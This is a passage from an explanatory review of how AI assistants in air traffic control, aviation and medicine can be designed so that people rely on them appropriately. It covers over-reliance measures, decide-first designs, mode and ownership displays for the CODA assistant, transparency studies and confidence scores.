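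Ibrahim and colleagues describe two better measures. The switch fraction is the share of decisions in which people drop their first answer and adopt the AI's. For numerical judgements, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moved towards the advice divided by how far they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a controller expects two aircraft to pass 8 nautical miles apart, the assistant predicts 4, and the controller settles on 5, the controller has moved 3 of the 4 miles toward the assistant's prediction, so the weight of advice is 0.75. Neither measure accounts for whether the person was right to change their mind. Chanda and colleagues therefore report two rates. When the physician was wrong and the AI was right, physicians adopted the AI's answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the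 AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. Ideally both rates would be 100%. A physician who always deferred to the AI would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

These measures all require people to give an answer before they see the advice. Answering first is itself one of the main remedies for over-reliance, so such studies may underestimate how much people rely on an assistant that gives advice before they have decided.

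### When deferring is the right decision

Ibrahim and colleagues note that researchers commonly define over-reliance as adopting an output when it is wrong. By that definition, people can avoid over-reliance only by knowing in advance which outputs are wrong. A fairer standard is whether the person had good reason to follow the assistant, given what they could have known at the time. The two standards differ greatly when the AI is much better than the person.

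Suppose that on very hard cases an AI is right 80% of the time and physicians are right 40% of the time. In a hundred such cases, a physician who always followed the AI would make 20 errors, and one who never did would make 60. An experiment that used only the 20 cases in which the AI was wrong would make the first physician look worse.

Physicians can also rely on AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians who had the model would probably have scored higher if they had deferred to it more. Measures that discourage people from following AI do harm in such cases, and a trial full of planted errors cannot measure that harm.

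Even when an assistant performs better on average, a professional should overrule it in cases where, given everything she can see, she is more likely to be right. The algorithm in the nurse experiment was weak on cases that nurses found easy, and an assistant may have no data on something the surgeon has just felt through an instrument. Ibrahim and colleagues expect the remaining errors of better systems to be more convincing and so harder to detect. I think the case for deferring is strongest where the assistant and the person work from the same information, as in a written case, and weakest where the person has relevant information that the assistant lacks.

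### Making people decide first, or wait

A forcing function is a design that stops users from quickly accepting advice, for example by withholding the recommendation until they have made a decision or by making them wait. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, conclude from earlier experiments that forcing functions reduce over-reliance but that people dislike using them. The paper gives no effect sizes. Zhang and colleagues also point out that users who must decide first get no help while deciding, when it would be most useful.

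Their experiment offers some indirect support for deciding first. Thirty-two airline pilots, in four groups of eight, had to choose where to land after their destination had closed. The AI's top recommendation was Hanover, but it had no data on traffic, and Hanover was filling up with other diverted flights. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI used only the information shown in its table. Even so, six of the eight pilots with recommendations chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of the eight without AI. The two who thought of traffic were among the three who had set the recommendations aside to reason for themselves.

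*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared the two orders with 70 clinicians. Diagnostic accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% with conventional resources, according to a summary of the trial. Deciding first brought no visible gain in overall accuracy, but this doesn't show how well it helps clinicians resist bad advice, since those who defer early to an AI that is usually right will score well. The dermatology physicians also decided first, yet they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when the AI's wrong answer seemed well sourced.

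Whether a delay is safe depends on the work. A controller should not have to wait ten seconds during a conflict, because two airliners flying head-on would use up half of their minimum separation in that time. A surgeon about to clip a duct can usually wait that long, and has reason to because the clip is hard to undo. She could name the duct aloud before the overlay appears, which would also let the rest of the team hear her reasoning. The same pause would be dangerous if the patient were bleeding.

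### Questions and explanations

An assistant can also ask questions instead of giving answers. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared six kinds of support for 108 people who were choosing meals for someone with diabetes. Questions from the AI did not significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.30) and required more mental processing than any other design. With 18 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a useful effect, and none of its tasks resembled an air traffic controller's work.

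Questions look more promising when they are about a plan the user already has. Zhang and Reicherts describe an experiment in which people explained an investment plan to an AI, which then added points they had overlooked. Their portfolios were slightly better diversified, and they made fewer trades, than when the AI only recommended investments. Participants were evenly split over which version they preferred, and some found writing out their reasons hard work. A controller who has a radio to answer could not write out reasons for each clearance, though a planner deciding on tomorrow's reroutes might be able to.

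Explanations have a poor record of protecting people from wrong advice, because they give people another reason to believe advice whether or not it is right. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

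Explanations can help when they are easier to check than the decision itself. In the dermatology study, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when physicians judged that a source supported its answer and 65.8% of the time when they judged that none did, so it was sensible to pay attention to the sources. The physicians went wrong when a source looked relevant but did not settle the question, and they had no quick way to find that out. An independent accuracy cue can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a gain of 7.6 percentage points from one in a trial with 72 physicians.

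### Helping before the decision

Zhang and Reicherts report that pilots in an earlier study would not trust AI recommendations blindly but did not want to check every one. In the diversion experiment, Zhang, Feger and colleagues also tried a display that listed nearby airports throughout the flight and highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, but made no recommendation. It was meant to let pilots form a plan before anything went wrong.

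Four of the eight pilots with this display chose Hanover without considering traffic, as did three of the eight who had both the display and recommendations. Both results are better than six of eight, but with groups this small the differences could easily be due to chance. Pilots also did worse with all three AI versions than with no AI. The highlights misled several pilots too: a red mark for a slightly wet runway put them off Berlin, even though they knew the wetness was harmless.

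After an engine failure, pilots who used the display chose an airport 99 seconds faster than pilots without AI, and those with recommendations alone were 85 seconds faster. Unlike a forced delay, this kind of continuous support adds no step at the critical moment, so it is a better candidate for a controller's screen. Its effect on over-reliance still needs to be tested in a larger trial.

Deciding first, waiting, questions and explanations all depend on the assistant giving some advice, so they don't help a controller whose conflict detector has given no alert. One way to reduce errors of omission is to make the absence of an alert more reliable. Zhang, Feger and colleagues describe a tool by Lindvall and colleagues that directs pathologists to regions of an image that may contain a tumour, without stating how likely that is. Its designers set it to miss as little as possible, so that a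 pathologist who finds no tumour in the suggested regions can be fairly sure there is none elsewhere. This also means that the pathologist has to check more harmless regions.

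## Showing whether the assistant is active and who holds each task

A quiet conflict detector should reassure a controller only if she knows that it is running and receiving radar data. A state signal gives her that knowledge. For any assistant, the state signals should answer six questions:

1. Is it on?
2. Is it receiving the data it needs?
3. What may it do by itself?
4. What is it doing now?
5. Is this task the assistant's or mine?
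6. How do I stop it?

You can rarely infer the other answers from one of them. A surgical overlay can be on while smoke blocks the camera. An assistant allowed to take over routine tasks may not have taken any. The crew at Nagoya knew which mode the autopilot was in but not how to leave that mode.

### Mode displays in the cockpit

Airliners show most of this information in a strip of short labels, called the flight mode annunciator, at the top of each pilot's main flight display. On an Airbus, separate columns show the modes that control thrust, climb or descent, and direction, and the last column shows which autopilots are engaged. Active modes appear in green, and blue is used for modes that are armed and will take over when a condition is met, such as the aircraft reaching the landing beam. When a mode changes, a box surrounds the new label for ten seconds. If an instrument loses valid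 data, a warning flag replaces the reading. To stop the autopilot, the pilot presses a button on the control wheel or sidestick, and a sound confirms that it has disconnected.

The armed label is the cleverest part of this design because it shows pilots a change before it happens. But the strip helps only pilots who look at it, and ten seconds is a short time for a pilot watching the runway. The labels also show the mode but not how to leave it.

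An autopilot flies one aircraft, so one strip can describe everything it is doing. The two pilots settle aloud which of them has control, with phrases such as "you have control" and "I have control". A controller's assistant might be handling three of fifteen flights, or a single task on each flight. The controller could not tell from an "ON" label whether the assistant was already dealing with the flight she was about to call.

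### What a voice assistant has to add

An assistant that takes spoken commands needs four more signals: that it is listening, that it has heard the command correctly, that it is working on it, and that it has finished. Suppose a surgeon says "overlay" to hide the colour on her screen, and nothing happens for two seconds. The microphone may be off, an alarm may have drowned out her voice, or the software may be slow. If the software was only slow and she repeats the command, the second "overlay" may switch the colour back on.

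A beep would show a controller that the assistant had heard something, but not what. The assistant can solve this by repeating the command, as pilots do when they read back clearances. A line of text beside the flight's label is probably better than a spoken reply, which would compete with the radio. The controller also needs to see whether her microphone is connected to the assistant or to the pilots. And "done" has to refer to the right event, since sending an instruction to a pilot is not the same as getting a correct readback.

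### CODA's three modes

Showing who holds a task is harder when the holder can change without anyone asking, as in adaptive automation, which shifts work between person and machine as conditions change. One example is CODA, the research assistant for en-route controllers. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes its three modes, which differ in authority.

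| Mode | What CODA does | What the controller does | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | Assigns every task | She keeps the task |
| Proactive-Light | Proposes to take over a task | Approves or rejects the proposal | She keeps the task |
| Proactive-Strong | Starts taking over a task and notifies her | Can veto the takeover or reclaim the task | CODA takes the task |

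The last column is the most worrying because ignoring a message means no in Proactive-Light but yes in Proactive-Strong, so a controller who is wrong about the mode will also be wrong about who has the task. Veyrié and colleagues kept to three modes because more would increase the risk of mode confusion, while having only manual and automatic modes could not distinguish proposing from acting.

### What CODA may never take

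CODA helps only with supporting tasks, such as changing an aircraft's transponder code (the four-digit number that identifies it to radar), assigning a standard arrival route, passing on routine weather information and preparing a handover to the next sector. It may never take over conflict detection, conflict resolution, emergencies, holding instructions, or any turn or change of level or speed used to separate or queue aircraft. If a flight is in a detected or suspected conflict, the controller keeps all tasks for that flight.

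The purpose of an instruction matters as well as its type. CODA is allowed to suggest a speed change to smooth the flow of traffic, but not to keep two aircraft apart. However, only the controller may know the purpose. Veyrié and colleagues point out that she may be deliberately delaying an instruction to keep her options open, waiting for a readback, or watching two aircraft that are not yet in conflict but might be soon. The software may not be able to tell a task she is holding back from one she hasn't got round to. So even an eligible task can be the wrong one for CODA to take, and she has to be able to see the takeover coming and refuse it.

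Swedish controllers wanted a similar division of tasks with DEMA, a different en-route assistant. Two of them tested it in a simulator and then discussed it in a workshop with other air traffic experts (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025, *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management*). The group thought DEMA could usefully coordinate traffic at the sector border. They were doubtful about letting it resolve a flight's conflicts, because any aircraft nearby might ask for a new route and they did not know how DEMA would react. They would trust it to check a direct route against restricted areas, but they wanted to check for conflicts themselves, which would take about ten seconds.

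Each of DEMA's prompts had a timer, and DEMA took a default action if the controller didn't answer before it ran out. Prompts like this should state the default action, because a controller who is too busy to answer gets the same result as one who chose it.

### Showing who has each task

CODA's screen has one column for the controller and one for the assistant. Each flight has a card with its tasks, which sits in the column of whoever is handling them. When CODA proposes a takeover in Proactive-Light, the card waits between the columns until the controller accepts or rejects it. In Proactive-Strong, a notice identifies the flight or task, gives a short reason and offers a veto. The current mode is always visible, and CODA signals every change of mode. A timeline beside the columns shows upcoming tasks, with horizontal lines marking when they need review or action.

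The controller can also reclaim a task after CODA has taken it. If she does so before a defined commit point, when CODA starts to carry out the task, the planned action is cancelled and the card returns to her column. After that point she gets the task back, but the action stands and she has to correct it through normal procedures. The screen therefore needs to distinguish a task CODA is holding from one it has started, or she may believe she has undone an action when she hasn't.

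The columns could also mislead her about who is responsible for a flight. In Veyrié and colleagues' design, a card in CODA's column means only that the assistant is managing certain tasks on that flight. It does not authorise CODA to separate the flight from others. But controllers usually think of a flight as belonging to someone, so she could easily see the card and assume that the whole flight was CODA's. Marking ownership beside each task would be safer, but it would make the screen more crowded.

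### When CODA changes mode

To choose a mode, CODA rates three things as low (1), medium (2) or high (3): the traffic, the controller's task load, and the controller's own need for support, which it estimates from body sensors. It rates each of them for the present and for the near future, and combines the two ratings into a score:

score = (present weight × present rating) + (prediction weight × predicted rating)

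The weights add up to 1. Veyrié and colleagues do not set values for them, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the present has a weight of 0.6 and the prediction 0.4. If traffic is medium (2) now and CODA predicts high traffic (3), the traffic score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. CODA then compares the highest of the three scores with a threshold. If the threshold for entering Proactive-Light is 2.2, a traffic score of 2.4 is high enough.

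CODA keeps the mode from flickering by setting a lower threshold for leaving a mode than for entering it. With a single threshold of 2.2, the mode would switch repeatedly if traffic stayed medium but the prediction wavered between medium and high, because the score would alternate between 2.0 and 2.4. The score must also stay past a threshold for a minimum time, called the dwell time, before the mode changes. In the table, the threshold for leaving Proactive-Light is 1.7, and the dwell time is one minute to move up a mode and two minutes to move down. The other two scores stay at 1.0.

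| Minutes | Traffic now, predicted | Score | One threshold (2.2), no dwell time | Two thresholds with dwell times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 2, 3 | 2.4 | Light | Manual, then Light from minute 1 |
| 2–4 | 2, 2 | 2.0 | Manual | Light |
| 4–6 | 2, 3 | 2.4 | Light | Light |
| 6–8 | 2, 2 | 2.0 | Manual | Light |
| 8–12 | 2, 1 | 1.6 | Manual | Light, then Manual from minute 10 |

The mode changes four times in the first six minutes with one threshold, but only twice in twelve minutes with CODA's rule. A one-minute dwell time by itself would only have delayed each change by a minute, because each score lasts two minutes.

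Proactive-Strong has a higher threshold. If it were 2.7, for example, a score's current and predicted values would both have to be high. CODA also needs a reliable enough estimate of the controller's state to enter this mode, and leaves it if the estimate becomes unreliable.

Using the highest score means, oddly, that one heavy load is enough to bring help but several moderate loads together are not. If traffic, tasks and need for support were all medium, both now and in the prediction, the score would be 2.0 and a controller in Manual would get no proposals. Yet she might well be busier than a colleague with heavy traffic and little else to do.

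The operator's state alone can also trigger a stronger mode. Veyrié and colleagues write that it can support switching to one when traffic or tasks are also demanding, but their formula doesn't require that demand. A drowsy controller in a nearly empty sector could therefore end up with even less to do, which would make it harder for her to stay awake.

The description of the rule and the list of transitions also differ on what happens when the estimate of the controller's state fails. In the description, Proactive-Light can continue on the basis of traffic and tasks, but in the list, CODA drops to Manual. If engineers followed the list, a loose electrode could switch off CODA's proposals in the middle of a traffic peak. The description is better because Proactive-Light does nothing without the controller's approval.

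Six ratings with three possible values each make 729 combinations. The CODA team condensed these into a decision tree of limited depth, for example four levels, so that designers and safety analysts could inspect them. The tree recommends more automation, less automation or no change. The team also collected 215 judgements about which change would suit a given combination, some from expert controllers and others from project partners and students. Veyrié and colleagues treat these judgements as preliminary input to the design, not as proof that controllers would accept the tree's recommendations.

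### Estimating the controller's state

According to CODA's *Description of the final validation platform* (2025), the system estimates the controller's state using a headset with eight electrodes that record brain activity and a second wearable device that measures pulse and skin conductance. Every minute, software calibrated to the individual uses these signals to rate workload, stress and fatigue as low, medium or high, and vigilance as low or high. A separate model predicts the same four states from the flights due to arrive.

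The predictions are less reliable than the live measurements. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) reports that predictions of workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well, while predictions of stress and vigilance were less accurate and tended not to change. Bonelli considers the live measurements reliable for all four states. Veyrié and colleagues are more cautious about such measurements in general. They note that many things besides a person's mental state can alter heart rate and similar signals, that studies disagree about some of the effects, and that other effects may appear only after a delay.

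CODA's reliability check offers some protection, since an estimate that the software rates as poor cannot unlock Proactive-Strong. But a clear signal may still lead to a wrong estimate that passes the check, for example when a controller's pulse is fast because she has just run up the stairs.

### What controllers asked for

Veyrié and colleagues refined the interface in three workshops in Toulouse between November 2023 and October 2024. Thirteen people from outside the research team took part, including eight controller instructors, each with more than 15 years of experience. The most specific demands came from the third workshop, which only two controllers attended.

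The participants wanted more time to veto a takeover and more notice of mode changes. The prototype gave the controller five seconds to veto, which they called "much too short". They said ten would be better and fifteen better still. They also wanted to be able to take back a task that CODA hadn't started. These requests are reasonable, because listening to one pilot's readback could use up the five seconds. A longer wait should also do little harm, since CODA may take only tasks that have no immediate effect on separation. The participants wanted five or six minutes' notice of a mode change because it affects how they plan their traffic, and they found three minutes uncomfortably short.

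They objected to the third column in the prototype's display, which was for unassigned tasks, and the designers removed it. They wanted CODA's information on the radar screen, with a symbol next to any value that CODA had changed. Veyrié and colleagues agree that the main signals belong close to the flight concerned, but warn against blending them in completely. A controller might then mistake a CODA suggestion for ordinary radar information, and the extra items could clutter a display she needs to keep aircraft apart. The symbol is a good compromise because it shows the controller where a value came from without making her look away from the traffic.

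They wanted to see much less about their own mental state. If there was a problem, the word "FATIGUE" would be enough, with details available on request. They also suggested that CODA could alert the supervisor if a controller was overloaded or tired.

The participants did not want to spend time checking what CODA had done, and one recommended moderate use so that controllers keep their skills. These wishes conflict, because an assistant that needs less checking is more useful during a busy hour but gives controllers less practice at the work it has taken over.

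Figures such as fifteen seconds come from only two controllers, so they are starting points for an experiment but would be a weak basis for a standard.

### CODA in the simulator

The design paper does not measure whether the design helps controllers, but Bonelli reports a companion evaluation in Madrid in March 2025, in which four controllers handled simulated traffic with CODA. Vigilance and situation awareness improved, stress and fatigue fell, and there were fewer conflicts at peak traffic. Mental workload did not change significantly, which Bonelli attributes to the controllers still learning the system and having to monitor the aircraft the AI was managing.

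The controllers tested a system quite different from the design in the paper. CODA offered whole flights instead of single tasks, partly because the simulator became unstable when other software read its data live. It made each offer between five and two minutes before the flight entered the sector. A second controller at another console played the role of the AI. Conflicts may therefore have fallen only because two controllers handle a traffic peak better than one.

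The improvement in situation awareness is also weak evidence, because the project measured awareness with questionnaires and people are poor judges of their own awareness. Better measures could not have established much either with only four participants.

CODA's notice about its final results lists workload among the improvements. The notice covers a workshop and an earlier simulation as well as the Madrid trial, so the improvement may have come from one of those rather than the trial. Bonelli's result is more specific, and it doesn't support the claim that workload improved.

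The unchanged workload is probably the most useful finding for designing state signals. Handing over a flight saves the controller some radio calls, but she may gain very little if she then has to keep watching it. CODA was also on a separate screen in this trial, although controllers in the workshops had warned against tools that split their attention. A yellow circle marked each flight that the AI was handling. A larger trial could test whether better placement of the other signals would reduce the monitoring.

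### Approving a takeover

An experiment with pilots helps in choosing between Proactive-Light and Proactive-Strong. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) had 24 US Army aviators do four simple tasks at once, such as keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks. Software automated some of the tasks according to a model of the aviators' workload. In half the sessions the aviators decided whether to accept the automation, and in the other half it started without their approval.

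When they had the choice, the aviators understood the situation better, and their workload was not significantly different. This is encouraging for Proactive-Light, because the extra decisions could have added to their workload. The aviators also spent less time watching the automated tasks. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as a sign of well-founded trust, but aviators who relied too much on the automation would also watch it less.

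The experiment also compared a fuller display of the automation's state and reasons with a sparser one. The fuller display increased workload and reduced situation awareness, so Vogl and colleagues recommend sparse displays with more detail on demand. The comparison varied state and reasons together, so we cannot tell which caused these effects. It was also a hard test of explanations because the software predicted workload only five seconds ahead, and a controller with several minutes' notice would have more time to read them. Still, the result agrees with what participants in the CODA workshops asked for. A sensible design would keep ownership and mode permanently visible and put most other information a click away.

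Asking for approval works only if someone can give it. The German Aerospace Center (DLR)'s *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* describes trials of DARWIN, a project that develops AI assistants for the cockpit. When the pilot simulated drowsiness, the system gave several levels of alert and shifted tasks to the machine. When the pilot simulated incapacitation, it began an emergency automatic landing. CODA has no equivalent because it is never allowed to separate aircraft, so if a controller collapsed, a colleague would have to take over the sector.

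## Showing what the assistant has taken into account and what it plans

A controller can know what state her assistant is in and still be unable to judge its advice. Suppose it proposes turning a flight ten degrees left to pass behind another. The display correctly shows that the assistant is on, that its radar data are current, and that the turn is only a proposal. But a third aircraft to the left is about to climb. The turn is fine if the assistant's calculation includes the climb, but it may create a new conflict if nobody has entered the climb into the system. The display looks the same in both cases, so the controller has to work out the problem herself, and the proposal saves her very little work.

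### Three levels of transparency

Transparency is the degree to which a system lets its users see how it reaches its output. In 2014, Jessie Chen and her colleagues published a prominent scheme for designing transparency, the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model. Its three levels follow the three steps of situation awareness. At level 1, the assistant shows what it is doing and plans to do; at level 2, it shows why, including its constraints; and at level 3, it shows what it expects to happen and how uncertain that is.

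For the proposed turn, level 1 would show the new heading and the point where the flight rejoins its route. Level 2 would mark the aircraft that rule out other solutions, and level 3 would show the predicted passing distance. The levels are independent, so a designer can show the expected result (level 3) without the reasons (level 2).

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews several experiments based on the model. In one, students directed unmanned vehicles with an assistant that recommended plans (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, 2016). They were best at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones when they saw all three levels, without being slower or reporting more workload. When Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different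 screen, students again performed best with the fullest display but took longer to respond.

Adding a small detail to an explanation can also undo its benefit. In another experiment in the review, participants guided a convoy while an assistant called RoboLeader recommended route changes. When it gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, they followed it less complacently and chose better routes. When it also gave the age of the information, such as "1 hour", the benefit disappeared. It is more likely that participants couldn't tell what an hour-old report of fog meant for their decision than that two extra words overloaded them.

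### Better at accepting good advice, no better at rejecting bad advice

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes a larger experiment, in which 131 students each made 200 choices between two unmanned vehicles. They had 25 seconds per choice, and the assistant's recommendation was wrong a quarter of the time. For half the choices, a sparse display showed only how much weight the assistant gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of detection. For the other half, a fuller display also showed its scores for each vehicle and the conditions it had taken into account, such as rain. If the assistant had overlooked rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on its graph, so an attentive student could find the mistake.

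With the fuller display, students accepted correct recommendations more often, decided faster and reported a slightly lower workload. They did not reject wrong recommendations any more often, and they became more inclined to agree with the assistant in general. Part of the reason may be that a missing symbol is hard to notice, as it was for the pilots whose descent indicator vanished in Sarter and Woods's simulator. Most advice from a good assistant is correct, so accepting it faster is a benefit. But the experiment provides no evidence that a fuller display protects against bad advice, and explanations also failed to protect clinicians from it.

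People may check an assistant's advice less when it shows them more information. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could verify the advice with a calculator, at a small financial cost. Those with the more transparent assistant used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* compared decisions made under 25-second and 12-second deadlines. Transparency improved accuracy, but it did not offset the harm done by the shorter deadline.

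*Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi) pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. This is weaker support for transparency than the vehicle experiments suggest, but an average over different displays and tasks is a poor guide to any particular one. A display's usefulness depends on which information it adds and whether the person can use it in the time available.

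### Hawk and Falcon

Project Bluebird has tried two kinds of added information with air traffic controllers. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's two agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules that its developers drew from expert interviews, training materials and instructors' comments. Falcon represents each flight's path as a series of points and altitudes, which it adjusts repeatedly, searching for safe and efficient plans.

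Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, had controllers watch both agents, Hawk and Falcon, run a simulated sector and comment aloud. When a controller selected a flight, coloured circles marked the aircraft that limited what it could safely do. Falcon's display also drew its complete plans as magenta lines. Hawk's did not, because Hawk doesn't plan beyond the next clearance. The findings are preliminary. The paper does not report how many controllers took part, and the sessions did not measure whether the displays improved decisions.

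The circles did let controllers diagnose a fault. Hawk had marked the aircraft TomJet as relevant because a faster one was behind it. But the follower was only 12 knots faster, which one controller called "basically nothing", and would gain one mile every five minutes. The controllers concluded that Hawk was too cautious about one aircraft catching up with another. If they had seen only an unnecessary instruction, they would have had to guess why Hawk gave it.

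The controllers could not explain everything Hawk did from the circles. They were baffled when it kept steering another flight, AKK8, that could have gone back to its own navigation. The circles showed which traffic Hawk was responding to, but not why it had failed to take the obvious step of releasing AKK8. In live operation, aircraft with missing data would also need their own mark, so that controllers didn't mistake them for harmless ones.

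Controllers liked seeing Falcon's complete plans but found them "a lot to interpret". Some of the difficulty arises because Falcon identifies the aircraft relevant to a flight, then the aircraft relevant to those, and optimises all their paths together. A single path would be easier to read, but showing it alone would hide the other flights' movements that make it safe. Choosing an algorithm like this therefore makes the display harder to design.

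### Why controllers distrusted safe behaviour

Procter and colleagues found that even a transparent and safe agent could fail to win controllers' trust because its work fell below their professional standards. One controller described growing more negative each time an agent failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. The exam that Carvell and colleagues gave the agents suggests a better explanation for this reaction than professional pride.

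Instructors from NATS graded Hawk and Falcon on three half-hour exercises from the exam for trainee controllers. Both agents kept aircraft separated throughout, but the assessor rated both unsatisfactory for safety. After its developers revised it, Hawk passed in controlling, planning and coordination in August 2025 but failed again on safety.

Trainees learn that they must *ensure* separation, which means a clearance should keep aircraft apart even if the controller gives no further instructions, the pilot responds slowly or the wind changes. To get a flight past crossing traffic above it, a controller can stop its climb 1,000 feet below that traffic until the two have passed. An agent might instead clear the flight all the way up because it predicts that the two will miss each other by 7 miles. Both methods may work in every exercise, but the second depends on the prediction being right.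 A display that showed only "7 miles" would make the two plans look equally good. A more useful display would show where the flight will end up if it gets no further instructions.

### How controllers learn to trust a tool

Controllers trust a tool more in some situations than in others. In *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield call these variations "trust contours". *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) describes how controllers find them. They remember unusual cases in which the tool misled them or a colleague, use what they understand about how it works, and compare it with other tools when in doubt. They are also trained never to rely on a tool alone.

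This makes the relevant-aircraft display useful beyond any single decision. A controller who has seen Hawk overreact to a slow catch-up can recognise the next overreaction and warn the rest of her shift. Controllers use shortcuts and leave more unsaid with familiar colleagues, but make their intentions explicit to newly qualified ones. An assistant could likewise show more while its users are learning how it behaves, and less once they know.

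### Should the assistant solve problems the controller's way?

Controllers might need fewer explanations if the assistant proposed what they would have done anyway. Westin, Borst and colleagues cite an earlier project, MUFASA, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. MUFASA gave sixteen controllers advice that was sometimes their own past solution in disguise. The controllers accepted their own solutions more often than other advice, and responded to them faster.

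Westin and colleagues took the idea further in MAHALO, a European project that ran simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later they returned for 18 short runs, each with one conflict and one piece of advice. The advice followed the controller's own style, the group's typical style, or an algorithm that ignored controllers' preferences. The display showed the proposed heading alone, with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or with both the diagram and a text explanation that included the intended passing distance.

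The results for style were mixed. The Swedish controllers agreed more with personal advice than with group advice in one scenario, and more with personal than with optimised advice in the other. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed more with the optimised advice than with the "personal" advice, which was supposed to match their own style. They changed the passing distance in the "personal" advice by an average of 1.6 nautical miles, compared with 0.5 for the optimised advice.

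The personal advice probably did not match each controller's own way of working closely, because the researchers had only six solutions per controller for each conflict, and most controllers did not solve the same conflict the same way each time. The optimised advice also came early in Italy and aimed for a passing distance of about 7 miles, while in Sweden it came later and aimed for more than 10. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, a conclusion that fits the Swedish results better than the Italian ones.

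The fuller displays had no significant overall effect, though the trend was towards less agreement. Controllers whose usual margin differed most from the optimised advice generally responded less favourably as the display showed more. Westin and colleagues argue that this is not a failure, because transparency should help people decide whether a solution suits them, including when it doesn't. For example, a controller who likes to keep 10 miles between aircraft has a reason to adjust advice that aims for 7, but she needs to see that target to do so.

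They suggest letting controllers adjust settings such as the separation margin within a system that otherwise optimises. This looks more practical than imitating a controller's whole style, because the controller can see and change a single number and the software doesn't have to infer it from a handful of examples. Close imitation also has a drawback that MAHALO did not measure. An assistant trained to copy a controller's habits may miss the same things she does, which would make its agreement with her a weaker check on her decisions.

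### How much to show, and when

The best evidence that showing more information slows decisions comes from ARTIMATION, another European project. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues showed 21 experts and students solutions to conflicts in three forms. The plain version displayed only the solution. A heat map added green and red areas for the safe and unsafe paths the algorithm had explored, and a storyboard added a sequence of steps, a less efficient alternative and the latest workable solution. Every expert preferred the plain version, mainly because it was easier to understand and let them decide faster. Participants also warned that the heat map could hide information on the radar.

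These are preferences, and people can prefer a display that doesn't help them catch errors. But the experts had up to a minute to study each solution and no other traffic to manage, so the extra detail would probably be a greater burden at work.

Even the plain version drew the new paths, listed the instructions in order and gave the minimum distance between the aircraft. In the terms of the transparency model, it already contained the plan and the main expected result. The experts turned down an explanation of the algorithm's search, so their preference is compatible with the case for more insight, provided that the insight concerns the traffic. Circles around relevant aircraft meet that condition and are quick to read, but nobody has yet shown that they help controllers reject bad advice.

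Whether controllers want reasons also depends on whether they agree with the advice. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) asked eight licensed controllers about an imaginary assistant. Seven wanted no explanation when its advice matched their own view, and only four wanted one when they disagreed. All eight wanted explanations for writing reports afterwards. For live traffic, one proposed a "Why?" button that would bring up a short text or highlight the relevant aircraft. Others suggested fuller explanations during radar replays. Hurter and colleagues' participants also saw more use for detailed displays in training and planning.

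A sensible default would be to show the proposed clearance, the relevant aircraft and the predicted passing distance together, early enough for the controller to choose something else. The assistant could show its plans for other flights on request and leave the rejected alternatives for the replay. The controller should see the relevant aircraft without having to press a "Why?" button. If she and the assistant have both overlooked the same climbing aircraft, she will agree with the proposal and have no reason to press the button.

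## Showing how sure the assistant is

To show a controller that a predicted passing distance of 6 nautical miles could turn out to be 4 or 8, an assistant has to estimate its own error, which is often harder than making the prediction.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

Many assistants that classify things, such as an overlay that labels tissue, are neural networks. The network's last layer gives each possible label a raw number, and a formula called softmax turns these numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The scores look like probabilities, but Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that softmax does nothing to make them match how often the network is right. A network can give labels a score of 0.9 and be right much less than nine times in ten, so displaying the highest score as the assistant's confidence can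 mislead users.

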